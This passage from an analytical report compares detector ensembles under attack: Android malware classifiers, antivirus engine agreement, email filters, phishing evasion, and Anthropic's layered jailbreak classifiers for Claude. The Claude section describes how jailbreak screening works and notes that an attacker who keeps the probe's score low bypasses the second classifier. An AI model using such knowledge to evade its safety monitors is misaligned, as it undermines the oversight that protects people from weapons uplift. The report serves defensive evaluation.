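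A second track used attacks on complete app files. DeepTrust was not an official entrant, but its detection rate fell only from 78.3% to 77.7%, while SecSVM's fell from 75.4% to 11.7%. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues give no results for the separate networks on this track, so it is unknown how much combining them helped. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) later used altered versions of the competition's apps to evade three other detectors at least 85% of the time, but it allowed more changes and did not test DeepTrust.

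### Averaging and checking in sequence

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that averaging is a weakness under attack, because the attacker only has to lower one combined score. They compared averaging with checking in sequence, using an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. Their published figures follow.

| Detector | Benign apps flagged | Malware caught, unmodified | 25 changes | 100 changes |
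|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.38% | 75.4% | 15.3% | 5.2% |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.06% | 81.4% | 31.4% | 10.0% |
| Average of the two | 0.52% | 79.6% | 21.3% | 5.8% |
| Sequence of the two | 1.66% | 85.0% | 40.1% | 10.6% |

The sequence in this experiment has no anomaly detector. It first flags an app if the trained network's score is at least 0.75. Otherwise, it flags the app if the ordinary network's score is at least 0.5, and then if the trained network's score is at least 0.5. The sequence is therefore an OR rule that flags an app if either score is at least 0.5. The 0.75 threshold affects only which score the system reports.

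Part of the difference between 21.3% and 40.1% comes from the sequence flagging more apps in general. It flagged 83 of the 5,000 benign apps, while the average flagged 26. Lowering the average's threshold until it also flagged 83 benign apps would have raised its detection rate, but Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues did not try this.

The average did worse than its better member because half of its score came from an unprotected network that is easy to fool, so this is a poor test of averaging in general.

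The table also contains an error. An OR rule made from these two networks must flag between 1.06% and 1.44% of benign apps, so the table's 1.66% is impossible. The published rate of 1.20% for the sequence using another adversarially trained network is also impossible, because that network alone has a false-positive rate of 1.56%. Both rates become possible if the rows for the two adversarially trained networks were swapped, and a figure elsewhere in *DeepTrust* supports this explanation.

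With the rows corrected, the sequence raised detection after 25 changes from 37.7% to 40.1% for one network and from 31.4% to 37.1% for the other. Two more pairs, with networks trained on softened labels, gave similar results. In all four cases, the sequence's detection rate was two to six percentage points higher than that of the better network alone, and it flagged about 0.1 points more of the benign apps. The gain is modest, and slightly lowering the single network's threshold might have achieved some of it.

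Combining models with the same weakness seems to add even less. In *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations*, Irawan and Atmajaya (2026) attacked two linear models and a simple ensemble of both, and found that the ensemble offered only a marginal improvement.

### Screening conversations with a chatbot

Anthropic uses an ensemble of classifiers to screen conversations with its chatbot, Claude. The classifiers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give help it should refuse, in this case with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs.

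The oldest design had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the chatbot's reply. Some harmful exchanges look innocent when either half is read alone, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads both together. People paid to find jailbreaks had more trouble with it. Dividing information among an ensemble's members can thus create a weakness if the evidence lies in how the parts fit together.

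The new classifier needed 50% more computation than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for a lighter method and chose a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of one). The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up, much as a simple spam filter does with words, then smooths the result over neighbouring tokens. Since the chatbot computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

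They then tested the probe, a small classifier and an even smaller classifier, alone and in pairs, on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts. They set every detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations. Few studies in this field compare an ensemble with its members at the same false-positive rate.

The probe alone did better than the smallest classifier and almost as well as the small one. Averaging the probe with the small classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. Averaging the two classifiers helped much less, although it needed more computation. Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's weights on the test data, which slightly overstates the pairs' performance, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the small classifier.

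They attribute this to diversity. The two classifiers' scores were more closely correlated than those of the probe and the small classifier. Both classifiers took the same text as input and were trained similarly, while the probe uses the chatbot's internal activity. This fits the formula for the variance of an average, which falls as the correlation between the averaged scores falls. However, the probe was also a better detector than the smallest classifier, so its advantage as a partner may not come from diversity alone.

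In the final design, the probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the small classifier. For those exchanges, the system computes a weighted sum of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses if the sum is high enough. Requiring both stages keeps refusals rare, but an attacker who keeps the probe's score low never reaches the classifier. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low enough to send many harmless exchanges to the classifier as well.

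The table compares the four designs. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as complete as an unguarded model's answer under a fixed scoring guide.

| Design | Computation | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
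| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Smaller classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design needs about a fortieth of the computation of the original single classifier. Newer models and better software had already cut the single classifier's computation to about a third. Combining detectors, by screening with the probe, reduced it by a further factor of about 14.

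The evidence on robustness is weaker than the evidence on cost. Participants could adapt to each system, so the live test was more demanding than the test on recorded exchanges. But even if the final design were as vulnerable as the two-stage one before it, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and would turn up one or none almost half the time. The designs also protected different versions of Claude, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions over the course of the testing. Nobody ran the same live test on either the probe or the classifier alone.

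Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run one of the company's models, and that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87% from the 0.38% published for the original system. The comparison in the table starts at 0.073% instead, and two of the simpler designs refused less often than the final one.

### How far antivirus engines agree

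Antivirus products are likely to be diverse because competing companies build them. Scano and colleagues submitted 100 malicious Android apps to VirusTotal, and on average only 27% of its roughly 70 engines flagged an app. The share fell to 22% when they re-signed the apps with a different certificate, which leaves the code unchanged, and to 13% after they modified the apps to avoid detection.

A majority vote of the engines would have missed the typical app even before it was modified. An OR rule would have caught the original apps and probably most of the modified ones, but it would also have raised a false alarm whenever any of the 70 engines did. ELSA used an intermediate rule to label the competition's data. It counted an app as malicious if at least ten engines flagged it and as benign if none did, and discarded the rest. About nine of the 70 engines (13 per cent) flagged the average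 modified app, so it would no longer have met the competition's definition of malware.

The effect of a new certificate suggests that some engines recognise particular files rather than what the files do, and such engines all fail together. Engines with low agreement can also miss the same files. Every engine on VirusTotal at first missed the files in EMBER2024's challenge set. If 70 engines each caught 27% of malware and made independent errors, the chance that all of them would miss a given file would be less than one in a billion.

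### Layered email products

Companies often add a second email filter to the one that comes with their mail service. Microsoft (2026) has published a year of figures on how much these additional filters contribute beyond its own filter, Defender. On average, they increased detection of malicious mail by 0.29%, of spam by 0.68%, and of promotional mail by 15%. In the latest quarter, the increases for malicious mail and spam fell to 0.13% and 0.28%.

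Microsoft has an interest in showing that customers need no other filter, but the larger problem is that its percentages do not include the share of malicious mail that Defender misses. A gain of 0.29 percentage points would remove more than half of the misses if Defender misses 0.5% of malicious mail, but only about 6% of them if it misses 5%. Microsoft also does not report how much legitimate mail the additional filters blocked.

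Independent tests measure whole products. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports on the September 2026 round of a quarterly test by the security publication Virus Bulletin. It covered ten commercial products and one open-source product. Nine of the ten commercial products earned an award, and one of the nine, from Bitdefender, blocked 99.994% of spam without blocking any legitimate mail. Half of the products tested do not appear in the report because their makers chose to keep their results private.

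Scores like these can change quickly. Coro caught 99.758% of spam in Virus Bulletin's December 2025 test and 92.759% in the March 2026 test, so the share it missed grew about thirtyfold. By June it had earned the higher of the two awards. One score for the whole product cannot show whether a layer failed, a setting changed or the spam became harder to detect.

### How real attackers get past filters

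Răileanu and Luca describe three phishing messages from the summer of 2026 that were difficult to block: a fake antivirus renewal in Dutch, an overdue invoice in German and a notice from a Romanian bank. None had an attachment. At least two passed a check that the message came from the domain it named, because the attackers had sent them from their own domains. The harmful content was on a linked page, which could change over time or look harmless to an automated scanner.

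Earlier rounds of the test contain similar cases. The June edition of Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026) describes a nearly empty message, sent through Microsoft's own systems, that became dangerous only after the user opened an attachment and followed a link inside it. In March, Virus Bulletin (2026) reported that attackers had inserted their content into otherwise trustworthy newsletters. In December, Virus Bulletin (2025) described a phishing campaign that used a newly registered domain and several redirects to avoid reputation-based filters.

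The experiments above mostly measure how well a detector copes with altered evidence, whereas these attackers withheld the evidence. Ten text classifiers of very different designs would all receive the same ordinary-looking invoice, and no voting rule could recover information missing from the message. A new ensemble member helps in such a case only if it brings new information, for example by following the link as a normal browser would. PDFrate's trees had the same problem with hidden PDF files.

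The security company VIPRE reported that 51% of phishing emails in early 2026 contained links, 27% had attachments and 19% used callback schemes, which ask the victim to phone a number (*Attackers favor widely trusted platforms while adapting to detection methods*, 2026). A link scanner and an attachment scanner are a diverse pair, but neither has anything to examine in a message that contains only a phone number.

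Virus Bulletin's examples are cases that its testers found notable, and they come from attackers who were caught, so they do not show how common each method is.

### Why field data rarely isolate the effect of combining

Measuring what an ensemble adds would require running it alongside its best member on the same traffic, with the same false-positive rate. Companies have little reason to do this. They change models, rules, blocklists and thresholds at the same time and judge the result by how the whole product performs. A fall in successful attacks after such an update could come from any of the changes, or from attackers moving to an easier target.

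The company also has to know what its product missed. A blocked message leaves a record, but a successful phishing email may be discovered only if the victim reports it. The attacks that every layer misses matter most for judging an ensemble, and they are the hardest to count because no layer raises an alarm.

If engineers recorded every layer's score for every input, they could later work out what each layer would have caught alone, which would solve part of the problem. But layered systems usually save computation by not running every layer on every input. In Anthropic's design, the second classifier never examines about 94.5% of the traffic, so the company's records cannot show which attacks that classifier would have caught among the exchanges the probe let through.
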